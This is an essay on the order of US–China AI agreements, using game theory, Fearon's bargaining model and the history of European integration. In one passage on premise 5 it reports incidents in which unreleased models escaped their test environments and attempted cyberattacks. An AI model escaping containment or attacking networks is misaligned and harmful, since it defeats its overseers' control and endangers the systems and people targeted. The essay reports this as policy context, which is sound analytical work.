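# Starting with the Easy Issues: The Order of International Agreements on AI

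## Easy and hard agreements, and the case for starting with the easy ones

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in how much they require of the governments that sign them. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a shared glossary, and little more by agreeing to an incident channel, a line through which one government warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. But a state that accepts development limits, which are binding restrictions on building more capable AI, such as caps on the computation used in training, may give up a military or commercial lead. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not agreed to any such limits.

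Governments that want both kinds of agreement have to choose an order. Under an easy-first strategy, they agree on low-stakes issues before attempting high-stakes ones, because they expect the early agreements to make the later ones more likely. Under a hard-first strategy, they negotiate the high-stakes limits first and settle technical matters during those negotiations or afterwards.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, clearly stated the easy-first view in *Beyond the AI Race* in May 2026. She calls the lack of trust between China and the United States the core constraint on cooperation, and she doubts that sweeping frameworks are realistic while it lasts. She would begin with technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, scenario exercises about system failures, talks on terminology, and work on a channel for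 incidents whose cause is uncertain. The list reflects the danger that one side's system malfunctions, the other side mistakes the failure for an attack, and events move too fast for anyone to find out. As precedent, she cites the hotlines and other confidence-building measures that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War, which make military intentions clearer without limiting forces. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published that September, Xiao (2026) added a modest starting point of emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could grow into crisis channels as the dialogue matures.

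MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are even more cautious in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary for the Brookings Institution. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and catastrophic errors in infrastructure. The two sides would not exchange concessions. The talks might eventually cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. They reject a suggestion from Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own.

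Neither proposal extends to limits on AI development. Xiao hopes for enough trust to manage shared risks, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals of the dialogue. Writing alone for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy went slightly further, presenting confidence-building measures as first steps towards a safety regime that China might also adopt. The full claim, that small agreements lead to binding limits, appears in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its appendix sketches a path that starts with a joint declaration and transparency measures, but as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. The two governments have so far kept to easy agreements. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue, a common term for AI and an incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S.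 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November they reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Other writers would start with the hard issues. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want the United States to use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal on the pace of development. They argue that the deal must be mutual because China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place.

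### Coordination problems and collaboration problems

How much trust an agreement needs depends on the kind of problem it addresses. The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished coordination problems from collaboration problems in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) and reprinted the argument in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). Duncan Snidal expanded on the distinction in 1985, and Lisa Martin later used the games that represent these two problems, along with others, to explain why states choose different kinds of institutions.

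In a coordination problem, states gain by acting alike, and once they settle on a common arrangement, no state gains by being the only one to leave it. Suppose states A and B each have their own scale for grading the severity of AI incidents. Each would like the other to switch, but both would rather share either scale than use different ones and misread each other's warnings. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are illustrative.

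| | B uses scale X | B uses scale Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses scale X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses scale Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both use scale X, B would prefer that both use Y, but if B switches alone its payoff falls from 2 to 0, so nobody has to police the agreement. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing in a strict sense, because leaving immediately makes a state worse off, without any retaliation. Secret cheating would be pointless, so a dissatisfied state threatens openly to leave, hoping to force a move to the arrangement it prefers. His examples include the common railway gauge in Western Europe and the rule that every air traffic control centre must have enough English speakers on duty. Reaching the agreement can still be difficult, and it gets harder the more the states disagree about which arrangement to adopt.

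In a collaboration problem, every country gains if all show restraint, but each gains more by breaking the agreement while the others comply. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, and the example here is a cap on the computation used to train AI.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit either way, and so does B, so both break it and get 2, though each would get 3 if both kept it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places AI development in this class, with no third party to enforce a bargain.

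An agreement of this kind therefore has to define cheating, make it visible and attach a consequence to it. According to Stein, this is why the US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms were so heavily institutionalised. If the numbers in the table are treated as payoff amounts, they can be used to estimate roughly how good the monitoring must be. Suppose that B discovers A's breach early with probability *p* and then breaks the limit too. By cheating, A gets 2 with probability *p* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 2*p*, compared with 3 for keeping the limit. Cheating is worse for A only when *p* is above one half, and a larger gain from cheating would raise that threshold.

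Two complications matter for AI. First, an issue can move from one class to the other. While radio frequencies were plentiful, states just registered the ones they used. As the band filled up, some came to prefer a jammed signal to no signal and began to demand planned allocation. Second, both tables assume that each state cares about its own payoff, but Stein points out that rivals who care only about their lead over each other have no common interest. In the second table, mutual restraint and mutual breach both leave that lead at zero, so neither state prefers the first to the second. The shared scale fails too, because B would rather have no common scale, with a gap of zero, than accept A's and fall one point behind. If both governments saw AI purely as a race, even the glossary would be a hard agreement.

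### The argument in five premises

The easy-first argument for development limits needs all of the following.

1. States can agree on some AI issues now at low risk.
2. Agreeing on them produces trust, pressure for more cooperation, or practical capacity such as monitoring tools.
3. These products carry over to high-stakes bargains.
4. The early agreements do not make the hard ones less likely.
5. The sequence can finish in time, before developers build the systems that the limits would forbid.

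An easy agreement may be worth signing even if some of these premises are false. A communication channel that keeps an accident from becoming a crisis is useful even if it leads to no further agreements. The premises are meant to support the further claim that easy agreements are the way to reach the hard ones.

Critics of that claim can argue that easy agreements succeed because they don't restrict competition over AI capability. In their view, a government that signs one can tell its public that it has acted, which reduces the pressure for harder measures. Officials who might have negotiated limits spend their time on glossaries and contact lists instead. Meanwhile, developers keep building, so by the time states trust each other enough to agree on a limit, it comes too late or requires a much larger sacrifice. The friendly meetings also reveal little about a state's intentions, because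 a state that planned to race ahead would have attended them too. The main worry is crowding out, where an easy agreement lowers the chance of a harder one that was otherwise attainable.

Even a small crowding-out effect can matter. Let *e* be the value of the easy agreement and *V* the value of the hard one. Let *h* be the chance of reaching the hard agreement in time by negotiating it directly, and *h′* the chance of reaching it in time after the easy one. Starting with the easy agreement is better when *e* + *h′V* > *hV*, which is the same as *h* − *h′* < *e*/*V*. If the hard agreement is worth fifty times as much as the easy one, a drop of more than two percentage points in its chances outweighs the gain. This comparison favors starting with the easy agreement, because it leaves out the possibility that governments could reach the hard agreement first and still sign the easy one afterwards.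 The best reply to the critics is that if direct negotiation was hopeless to begin with, *h* is close to zero, so starting with the easy agreement can hardly lower the chances of the hard one.

### What would count as evidence

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, because we can look for existing agreements between hostile states. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) bases its list of subjects on historical evidence that dialogue can coexist with strategic rivalry. Whether such agreements are low risk has to be tested separately. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked which safety research rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing secrets or giving a partner the chance to do harm. They judged that work on verification mechanisms and shared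 protocols may be suitable. (They use "coordination" for parallel action and "collaboration" for joint work, which differs from Stein's usage.) The premise would be weakened if joint projects leaked secrets or sped up a rival's progress, or if states failed to agree on even the most mundane subjects. Xiao herself gives a reason for doubt. She writes that progress in official talks is likely to depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, which would mean that the first steps require some of the trust they are supposed to create.

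A signature is weak evidence for premise 2, and changed behaviour is much stronger evidence. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander offer this as a model, but they stress that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, which makes it a poor test of trust. The agreement had little depth, meaning that it hardly changed what either state would have done anyway. It also contained no costly signal, an act that a state intending to exploit its partner would be unlikely to take. A partner that made a real sacrifice to comply would reveal more about its intentions.

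Practical capacity is easier to observe than trust. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. They say it facilitated progress on arms control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an equivalent for AI: if the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips now, a secret data centre would become much less likely later. Such tracking raises *p* in the calculation above, whatever the two governments think of each other. However, it is also much more intrusive than a glossary, and a state with something to hide might refuse it.

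Whether trust itself carries over, as premise 3 claims, depends on what the rivals want. If the 3s and 4s in the second table are swapped, each state likes mutual restraint best, which Stein calls an assurance game. Trust is enough in that game, because a state that expects its partner to keep the limit wants to keep it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state with the same expectation still does better by cheating. So a reputation for reliability on small matters helps with development limits if both governments would prefer restraint and only doubt each other, but it helps much less if each would take a decisive lead when it could get one. A high-stakes agreement that used the inspectors, methods or working relationships of an earlier, easier one would be evidence for premise 3, while decades of smooth technical cooperation between states that kept refusing limits would be evidence against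 it.

Early agreements may also make little difference if governments' beliefs about AI risk matter more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that states may place more confidence in terms with a successful precedent, but it assumes that precedent, verifiability and sovereignty all matter less to governments that believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk. This is a modelling assumption, not a finding. If it is right, a frightening accident could do more than years of talks to persuade governments to limit AI development.

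Premise 4 is the hardest to test, since it concerns a negotiation that did not happen. Evidence against it would be cases in which a harder agreement was within reach, governments settled for the easier one, and the push for the harder one then faded. An easy agreement with no hard one after it is not enough, because the hard one may never have been attainable. Evidence for the premise would be cases in which negotiators kept their mandate and the public stayed interested after the first success. Overreaching also carries risks. A working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, writing about US–China relations in general, preferred incremental progress in areas of low sensitivity to "big, flashy deals" and warned that one-sided bargains may provoke a backlash that leaves the relationship less stable (NCAFP 2026).

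Premise 5 concerns the time available. Evidence for it would be earlier cases in which first steps led to binding limits within a few years, weighed against how fast AI is now advancing. The pace of diplomacy so far has not been encouraging. Xiao notes that the two governments went more than two years after May 2024 without an official conversation on AI. Goldstein and Salib report that by October 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development, after incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A gradual sequence will have more time if developers do slow down. Otherwise, even a sequence that builds trust as its advocates hope could reach limits on development only after the systems they were meant to cover already exist.

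## Which AI issues are easy and which are hard

Premise 1, that states can agree on some AI issues now at low risk, has to be tested issue by issue. There are four things to ask about each issue: what a state would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, what it would give up by keeping it, whether the parties want different versions, and whether anyone could detect a breach. An issue is easy when a state would gain nothing by cheating and give up little by complying. Disagreement over which version to adopt can delay even an agreement that no state would later break. Detection matters mostly where a state would gain by cheating.

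The table applies these questions to seven issues. The grades are judgements, and they could change if the same agreement were worded differently. Testing standards are common rules on which tests a model must undergo and how developers report the results. An exchange of evaluation methods goes further, because the parties share the testing techniques themselves. Human control of military decisions has two rows because nuclear launch differs so much from other military decisions.

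| Issue | Gain from a quiet breach | Cost of keeping it | Dispute over the version | Can others see a breach? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | None | Almost none | Some | Yes, in published texts | Easy |
| Testing standards | Small if voluntary, larger if a failed test delays a release | Higher for firms used to other rules | Strong | Partly | Medium |
| Incident channel | Hides a failure | A warning can expose a weakness | Little over the line, more over what to report | Rarely, because silence looks like calm | Easy to open, hard to use honestly |
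| Exchange of evaluation methods | Learn from the partner, hold back the best | Techniques and secrets that help a rival | Some | Hardly | Medium to hard |
| Human control, nuclear | Very little | Very little | Little | Hardly | Easy |
| Human control, other military | Speed in combat | Slower decisions | Strong | Hardly | Hard |
| Tracking of AI chips | A hidden stock of computing power | Reveals the size and location of data centres | Strong | Partly | Hard |
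| Training limits | A lead in capability | Military and commercial gains forgone | Very strong | Partly, and less as training needs fewer chips | Hardest |

### Agreeing on the version

Even the name of the technology has caused some difficulty. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September 2026 summit. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council's text called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The mismatch does little harm, because everyone knows what both terms refer to. It would matter more if a duty depended on a definition. For example, if governments had to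 report AI incidents, a definition that left out military systems would exempt accidents involving those systems.

Standards raise the stakes, because companies that already follow the winning version save money and the others have to adapt. In a 1991 study of global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states worried less about cheating than about which of several workable arrangements to adopt, and that relative power largely decided the outcome. Telecommunications rules had caused little conflict before the 1980s, but new technology then gave states reasons to want different rules. Bucknall and colleagues describe a more recent case involving World Trade Organization rules, which require members to use international standards instead of domestic ones to prevent favouritism. They write that in practice this has given Chinese actors cover to make foreign companies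 in China follow telecommunications standards that Chinese actors had largely pushed through themselves. They add that such misuse is the exception.

The United States and China also disagree about who should write the rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) found that the two governments' policy statements conflict over the role of the United Nations and the values that AI governance should reflect. Negotiators of a testing standard would have to settle some of these disagreements, or avoid them by keeping the standard minimal.

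James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that in nearly every agreement states face the problem of bargaining over which deal to adopt and then the problem of enforcing it. He therefore rejected the division of issues into coordination and collaboration problems, on which the usual idea of an easy issue depends. He allowed that a very few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may be self-enforcing.

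In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, so they hold out until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can gain temporarily by cheating. A state that cares more about the future is less tempted to cheat, since it has more to lose if cooperation collapses. But it also has more reason to hold out, since the future benefits of better terms matter more to it. In Fearon's example, each state's favourite deal is 20 per cent better for it than the other deal, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average delay in the slowest equilibrium is then one year. By the same formula, halving the discount rate doubles the delay. The result is less certain when states can compromise between the two deals, as they often can with standards.

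Governments therefore have reason to bargain for a long time over a standard that will last for decades. Fearon's model also makes quick agreements harder to interpret. When leaders expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. So when two governments quickly sign a statement on AI, the issue may have been easy, or neither side may expect the statement to bind anyone.

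### What cooperation gives away

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical AI safety on four risks of working with a rival: a general advance in dangerous capabilities, a capability gain for the rival alone, exposed secrets, and an opportunity to do harm. Shared protocols were the safest area, with minimal risk in all four categories, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research was next, with minimal risk in the two capability categories and minimal to moderate risk in the others. A partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to fake compliance, though open-source development and rewards for finding flaws would make that harder.

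Evaluations and shared infrastructure were rated riskier. Both were minimal to moderate risks on the capability questions and moderate on exposing secrets. Infrastructure was also a moderate risk on the opportunity for harm, because a partner can tamper with shared computers or put them to other uses. The ratings are the researchers' own assessments of joint research. They don't compare the benefits or cover what happens once a treaty is in force. Research on verification can be low-risk even though chip tracking is hard, because two governments can safely design an inspection method together and still find the inspections very intrusive.

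Sharing an evaluation can help another developer build the capability it measures, a risk that is easy to miss. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, so a developer can train a model on those tasks by rewarding high scores. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives offensive cyber operations as its example. Evaluators also look for techniques that get the best performance out of a model, and these can be useful in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks and was later built into some models' standing instructions by their developers. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most such techniques eventually, but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter.

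How much an exchange of tests reveals depends on what the tests are for. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing tests for false or biased content, but much more in sharing tests that draw on specialist knowledge of weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange that would include weapons-related tests but keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Without access to each other's models, neither side could easily tell whether the other had shared its best methods or only older ones.

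Both analyses place incident reporting among the safer issues. RAND suggests that the United States could learn from China, whose three existing regulations on AI systems all require some form of it. But explaining how a reporting scheme works is much safer than warning a rival about an actual failure. A government that tells its rival that a military AI system has failed also reveals that it uses the system and perhaps how to make it fail again. It therefore has a reason to wait until it has fixed the fault, or to say nothing, and the rival cannot tell whether silence means that nothing has failed or that a failure is being hidden. The government has less reason to stay silent if the rival can already see the effects, for example when a runaway system is attacking the rival's networks, because a warning then reveals less and silence risks retaliation. It is therefore easier to agree on a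 channel for reporting accidents that could look like attacks than on a duty to report every serious failure.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. According to RAND, the United States held back from sharing the technology with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if they were safer. The Soviet case is good evidence for premise 1, but only for help that a state can give without revealing much else.

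### Promises that are hard to check

The 2024 pledge on nuclear launch decisions is easy even though outsiders could hardly detect a breach, because each government wanted human control anyway. That reasoning doesn't extend to other military decisions, where a faster automated response could win a battle. AsiaOne reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, and the second might not. Under either version, an outsider could not see whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved what the system proposed. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which is plausible for nuclear launch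 but much less so for weapons whose value lies in their speed.

Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to count than algorithms. But a rival could use a register of chips to learn where a country's computing power is and how much it has. China would also have reason to suspect that the United States wanted the register to enforce its export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A register would also have gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

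Limits on training have the same weakness. A developer could split a large training run among several small data centres, and a state could disguise training as the ordinary use of finished models, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better algorithms make the problem worse because they let developers do more with fewer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes could still work when developers spread training across small sites.

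Fearon's model shows how quickly monitors would have to work. It assumes that both sides abandon the deal for good once one discovers a breach. Let *s* be what a state gains each year while both comply, *a* what it gains each year while cheating undetected, and *c* what it loses each year without a deal. Let *r* be the rate at which it discounts the future and Δ the time its partner needs to detect and answer a breach. The state will keep the deal if

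*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *s*)].

In an illustrative example with *s* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the deal survives a detection lag of almost seven years if cheating yields 2 a year. If cheating yields 10 a year, because a secret lead in AI is so valuable, the partner has about 18 months to detect it. If leaders also discount the future at 50 per cent, perhaps because they expect the race to be over soon, the partner has about three and a half months. A lopsided deal leaves even less time, since the side with the worse terms loses less when cooperation ends.

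Bargaining over limits has hardly begun. In November 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments would have to agree that they want limits before they could negotiate where to set them.

### Could stopping be easier than it looks?

Katja Grace (2026) questions whether the last row of the table is so hard. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts, she asks what exactly prevents a halt to building more dangerous AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and have said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. Grace doubts that a pause would fail if these four decided together that they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she thinks they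 could win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause. She answers the objection that China's leader would also have to agree by asking whether he refuses to talk, cannot respond to incentives, or wants nothing that they could offer. She suspects that the four have not tried very hard.

The best reply is that parties who all want a pause could still disagree about which pause to have. Stopping at once would preserve the American lead, while letting China catch up first would require American companies to wait for their rivals. The parties would also have to agree on how long the pause lasts, which research it covers and who inspects the data centres. Each would have reason to hold out for better terms, especially if it expected the pause to last. Company heads cannot commit their governments to any of this, and the verification problems would remain even if they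 could. Grace relies on the companies' ingenuity to police the pause and does not say how they would find a hidden training run.

Still, Fearon's model partly supports her. If leaders believe that an unrestrained race could end in disaster, the cost of having no deal (*c*) rises, which shortens the bargaining and makes cheating less attractive. In the example where cheating yields 10 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, raising *c* from 1 to 20 extends the tolerable detection lag from 18 months to more than eleven years. A leader who feared even his own secret programme would also gain less from cheating. But this works only if the leaders who control the programmes hold the belief, and neither side can easily verify what the other fears.

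Grace's question also matters for the order of negotiations, since the case for starting with easy issues is strongest if direct talks on limits are hopeless. If the main obstacle is that nobody powerful has seriously tried such talks, diplomats may be underestimating both their chances of success and the harm of delaying them.

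## Spillover and the record of European integration

Premise 2 is that easy agreements produce something that makes harder ones more likely. One candidate is spillover, in which cooperation in one field creates pressure to cooperate in others. It can work even between governments that don't trust each other, because the pressure comes from practical problems and from people who would gain by solving them. Political scientists developed the idea while watching Western Europe, where six countries pooled their coal and steel industries in 1952. That arrangement grew into the European Union (EU), whose members share a single market and, in most cases, a currency. Two of the six, France and Germany, had fought three wars in seventy years. If small steps made them partners, the easy-first strategy has an impressive precedent.

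### From common needs to spillover

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in London, proposed a way around national rivalry in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. The League of Nations had failed, and many of his contemporaries wanted a federation of states instead. As Rosenboim explains in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013), Mitrany thought that legal pacts were bound to fail because their members would put immediate interests ahead of enforcement, and that a federation would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale. He wanted governments to set up separate agencies for needs that no country could meet alone, such as transport or currency exchange, and to limit each agency's authority to its task. States would survive, but frontiers would matter less as these services multiplied. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public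 body created to develop a river basin spanning several states.

Mitrany's approach, functionalism, has a lot in common with the proposals for US–China talks on AI. In both, experts take up a practical problem, and nobody has to settle who is the stronger power. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, objects that he put too much faith in common needs and ended up suggesting that debates among experts could resolve political conflicts. History gives some support to that objection. France and Germany belonged to the international telegraph and postal unions for decades before 1914, and mail crossed their border reliably, but they still went to war.

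Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, added a political mechanism to the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), which used the European Coal and Steel Community as its case study. Mitrany had paid attention to popular support and had not confined his agencies to any region. As Niemann and Schmitter explain in *Neofunctionalism* (2009), Haas was more interested in elites, organised interests and the influence that regional institutions could gain for themselves. He defined integration as the process in which political actors in different countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre. His theory became known as neofunctionalism, and later writers distinguished three kinds of spillover within it.

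Functional spillover begins with a technical problem. Suppose that governments abolish tariffs on coal, but the national railways still charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal. The common market in coal then works badly until the governments also agree on transport rates. In this kind of spillover, the ministers and officials responsible for the first agreement push for further integration, because they must either extend the agreement or watch it fail. Niemann and Schmitter stress that the problem has this effect only if the people in charge find it serious enough to act on.

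In political spillover, groups inside each country push for further integration. A steel company that sells across the border wants cheaper transport and lobbies the new institution as well as its own government. Trade unions and political parties do the same, and if they like the results they press their governments for more. Haas concentrated on these private groups. His fellow neofunctionalist Leon Lindberg paid more attention to civil servants, thousands of whom met in European working groups and got used to looking for joint solutions.

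Cultivated spillover depends on the staff of the common institution, at first the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority and later the European Commission. They have an interest in a larger mandate. They also know what each government wants, so they can put together package deals in which a government gives way on one subject and gains on a related one. Haas called this "upgrading the common interest" and contrasted it with ordinary diplomacy, where the most reluctant government limits what can be agreed.

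Haas at first thought the sequence was more or less automatic. He predicted that a European political community would emerge by 1970, before the Rome Treaty's twelve-year transition ended. By the early 1960s, neofunctionalists had stopped assuming that integration had a fixed end point. Lindberg added that the first task had to depend naturally on other tasks and that governments had to want to continue.

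### The heart of the artichoke

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, thought the sequence would stop well short of political union. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) accepted that the method worked for economic welfare, where a government that loses on one decision can expect to gain on the next. But he argued that gains elsewhere, least of all on lesser issues, could not make up for a loss on a vital issue. When survival or world standing is at stake, he thought, a nation prefers to rely on itself, even if that is also risky.

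The functional method rested on the assumption that governments would let their sovereignty be eaten leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that "even an artichoke has a heart", and that governments would grow more watchful as they gave up more. Early success therefore makes the next stage harder, since it brings the parties to the questions they had been able to avoid. The six could agree on tariffs without deciding whether Europe was to be a new great power or a way of escaping power politics, but agreement on defence required that decision. He also expected quarrels over security to spoil cooperation on welfare. Similarly, in July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

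Hoffmann's point about watchful governments creates a problem for easy-first diplomacy. If spillover is strong and leaders expect it, they will judge the first agreement by where it leads. A government opposed to caps on training would have a reason to refuse even a glossary if it expected the glossary to lead to caps. The strategy could still work if leaders failed to notice, but this is less likely because its advocates publish their plans. It could also work if leaders were undecided about limits and wanted to keep the option open, which is probably the most favourable realistic case.

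He added that functional integration suits small countries better than large ones. A small country has fewer ambitions abroad to protect, and common institutions give it more influence than it would have bargaining directly with a bigger neighbour. He compared supranational officials facing the larger powers to Jonahs trying to turn whales into jellyfish. In an agreement between the United States and China, both parties would be large powers.

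Haas retreated in the following decade. In a 1975 essay on the obsolescence of regional integration theory, he argued that scholars should subordinate the subject to the wider study of interdependence. Andrew Moravcsik used that line as an epigraph in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), Haas listed three of the theory's assumptions that fitted governments' behaviour less and less: that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, that members would put ties with one another ahead of ties with outsiders, and that they would proceed by small, separate decisions without an overall plan. He wrote that most European governments had stopped behaving this way after 1968.

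He later softened this verdict, judging in the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe* that revised versions had revived the theory. In one of them, his former student Philippe Schmitter treats spillover as just one possible result of an early agreement. Governments may instead set up more specialised bodies that remain under their own control ("spill-around"), keep cooperating without changing the institutions, or withdraw from earlier commitments ("spill-back"). An arrangement can also settle into a stable state in which it only maintains itself, which Schmitter calls encapsulation. A US–China dialogue on AI would be encapsulated if it met every year and produced useful papers but never addressed limits on AI development.

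### What caused each step

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Jean Monnet, a French planning official, had largely drafted the plan. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined France and Germany in signing the treaty in 1951, and the High Authority started work in 1952. The motive was the danger of another war, and no earlier technical agreement caused the step. A one-sided arrangement was already in place, the International Ruhr Authority, through which the victors supervised the output of Germany's main industrial region.

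Governments attempted the hardest step, a common army, almost immediately. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe. That October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German units without re-creating a German national army. The six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, but the French National Assembly rejected it on a procedural motion on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. The coal and steel plan had supplied a model for the Community's institutions, but it had not caused the attempt, since Pleven made his proposal before the coal treaty was signed. The failure is therefore a weaker test of spillover than it looks, especially as the High Authority had been at work for only two years and the lobbyists and officials in Haas's theory had had little time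 to change anyone's mind.

The theory has more trouble explaining what happened next. By late October 1954 the governments had agreed on a substitute. West Germany would join NATO, the US-led military alliance, and promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. An agency of the new Western European Union would check that it kept this promise. Britain promised to keep forces on the continent. Western Europe therefore got a binding arms limit with inspections about two months after the supranational plan collapsed. The limit came from security guarantees and West Germany's wish to recover its sovereignty, and no one has shown that cooperation on coal and steel contributed much.

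The Rome treaties of 1957, which created the European Economic Community and the atomic energy agency Euratom, support Haas's theory better. Niemann and Schmitter describe them as spillover from coal and steel. The same six countries took part and adapted existing institutions, and some important groups had changed their minds. West Germany's Social Democrats, for example, voted against the coal and steel treaty but for the Rome treaties. The earlier agreement helped to cause the Rome treaties by providing institutions and experienced supporters, but the demand for wider trade did not grow out of problems in the coal trade. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, had been pressing for a general customs union since 1952, partly because he doubted that integration one sector at a time would get far. Monnet favoured atomic energy as the next sector, but Euratom turned out to matter much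 less than the common market.

In 1965 an attempt at cultivated spillover failed badly. The Commission, led by Walter Hallstein, offered France a farm-funding deal that it wanted, but tied the deal to an independent revenue for the Community and more power for the European Parliament. President Charles de Gaulle also disliked the coming move to majority voting. In July 1965 his ministers began staying away from the Council, where the governments took decisions, which started the empty-chair crisis. They returned in January 1966 after the Luxembourg compromise, which recorded the French view that when a very important interest was at stake, discussion must continue until everyone agreed. Earlier integration helped cause the crisis, since the farm policy had given the Commission something to bargain with. The crisis is also evidence for Hoffmann's picture of watchful governments. Yet the members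 completed their customs union ahead of schedule, and later neofunctionalists could point out that the Community kept acquiring new tasks in the long run.

Earlier agreements contributed more to the single market. By 1968 the members had removed tariffs on trade with one another, which left differing national product rules as a more visible obstacle, and exporters wanted it removed. The European Court of Justice helped them in 1979 by ruling that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. In the Single European Act of 1986, governments accepted majority voting on most of the legislation needed to complete the market by the end of 1992. Niemann and Schmitter cite work by Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman that also gives weight to competition from outside Europe. Spillover can explain why the obstacles had become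 so annoying, but it explains less well why governments acted in the mid-1980s after tolerating them for years.

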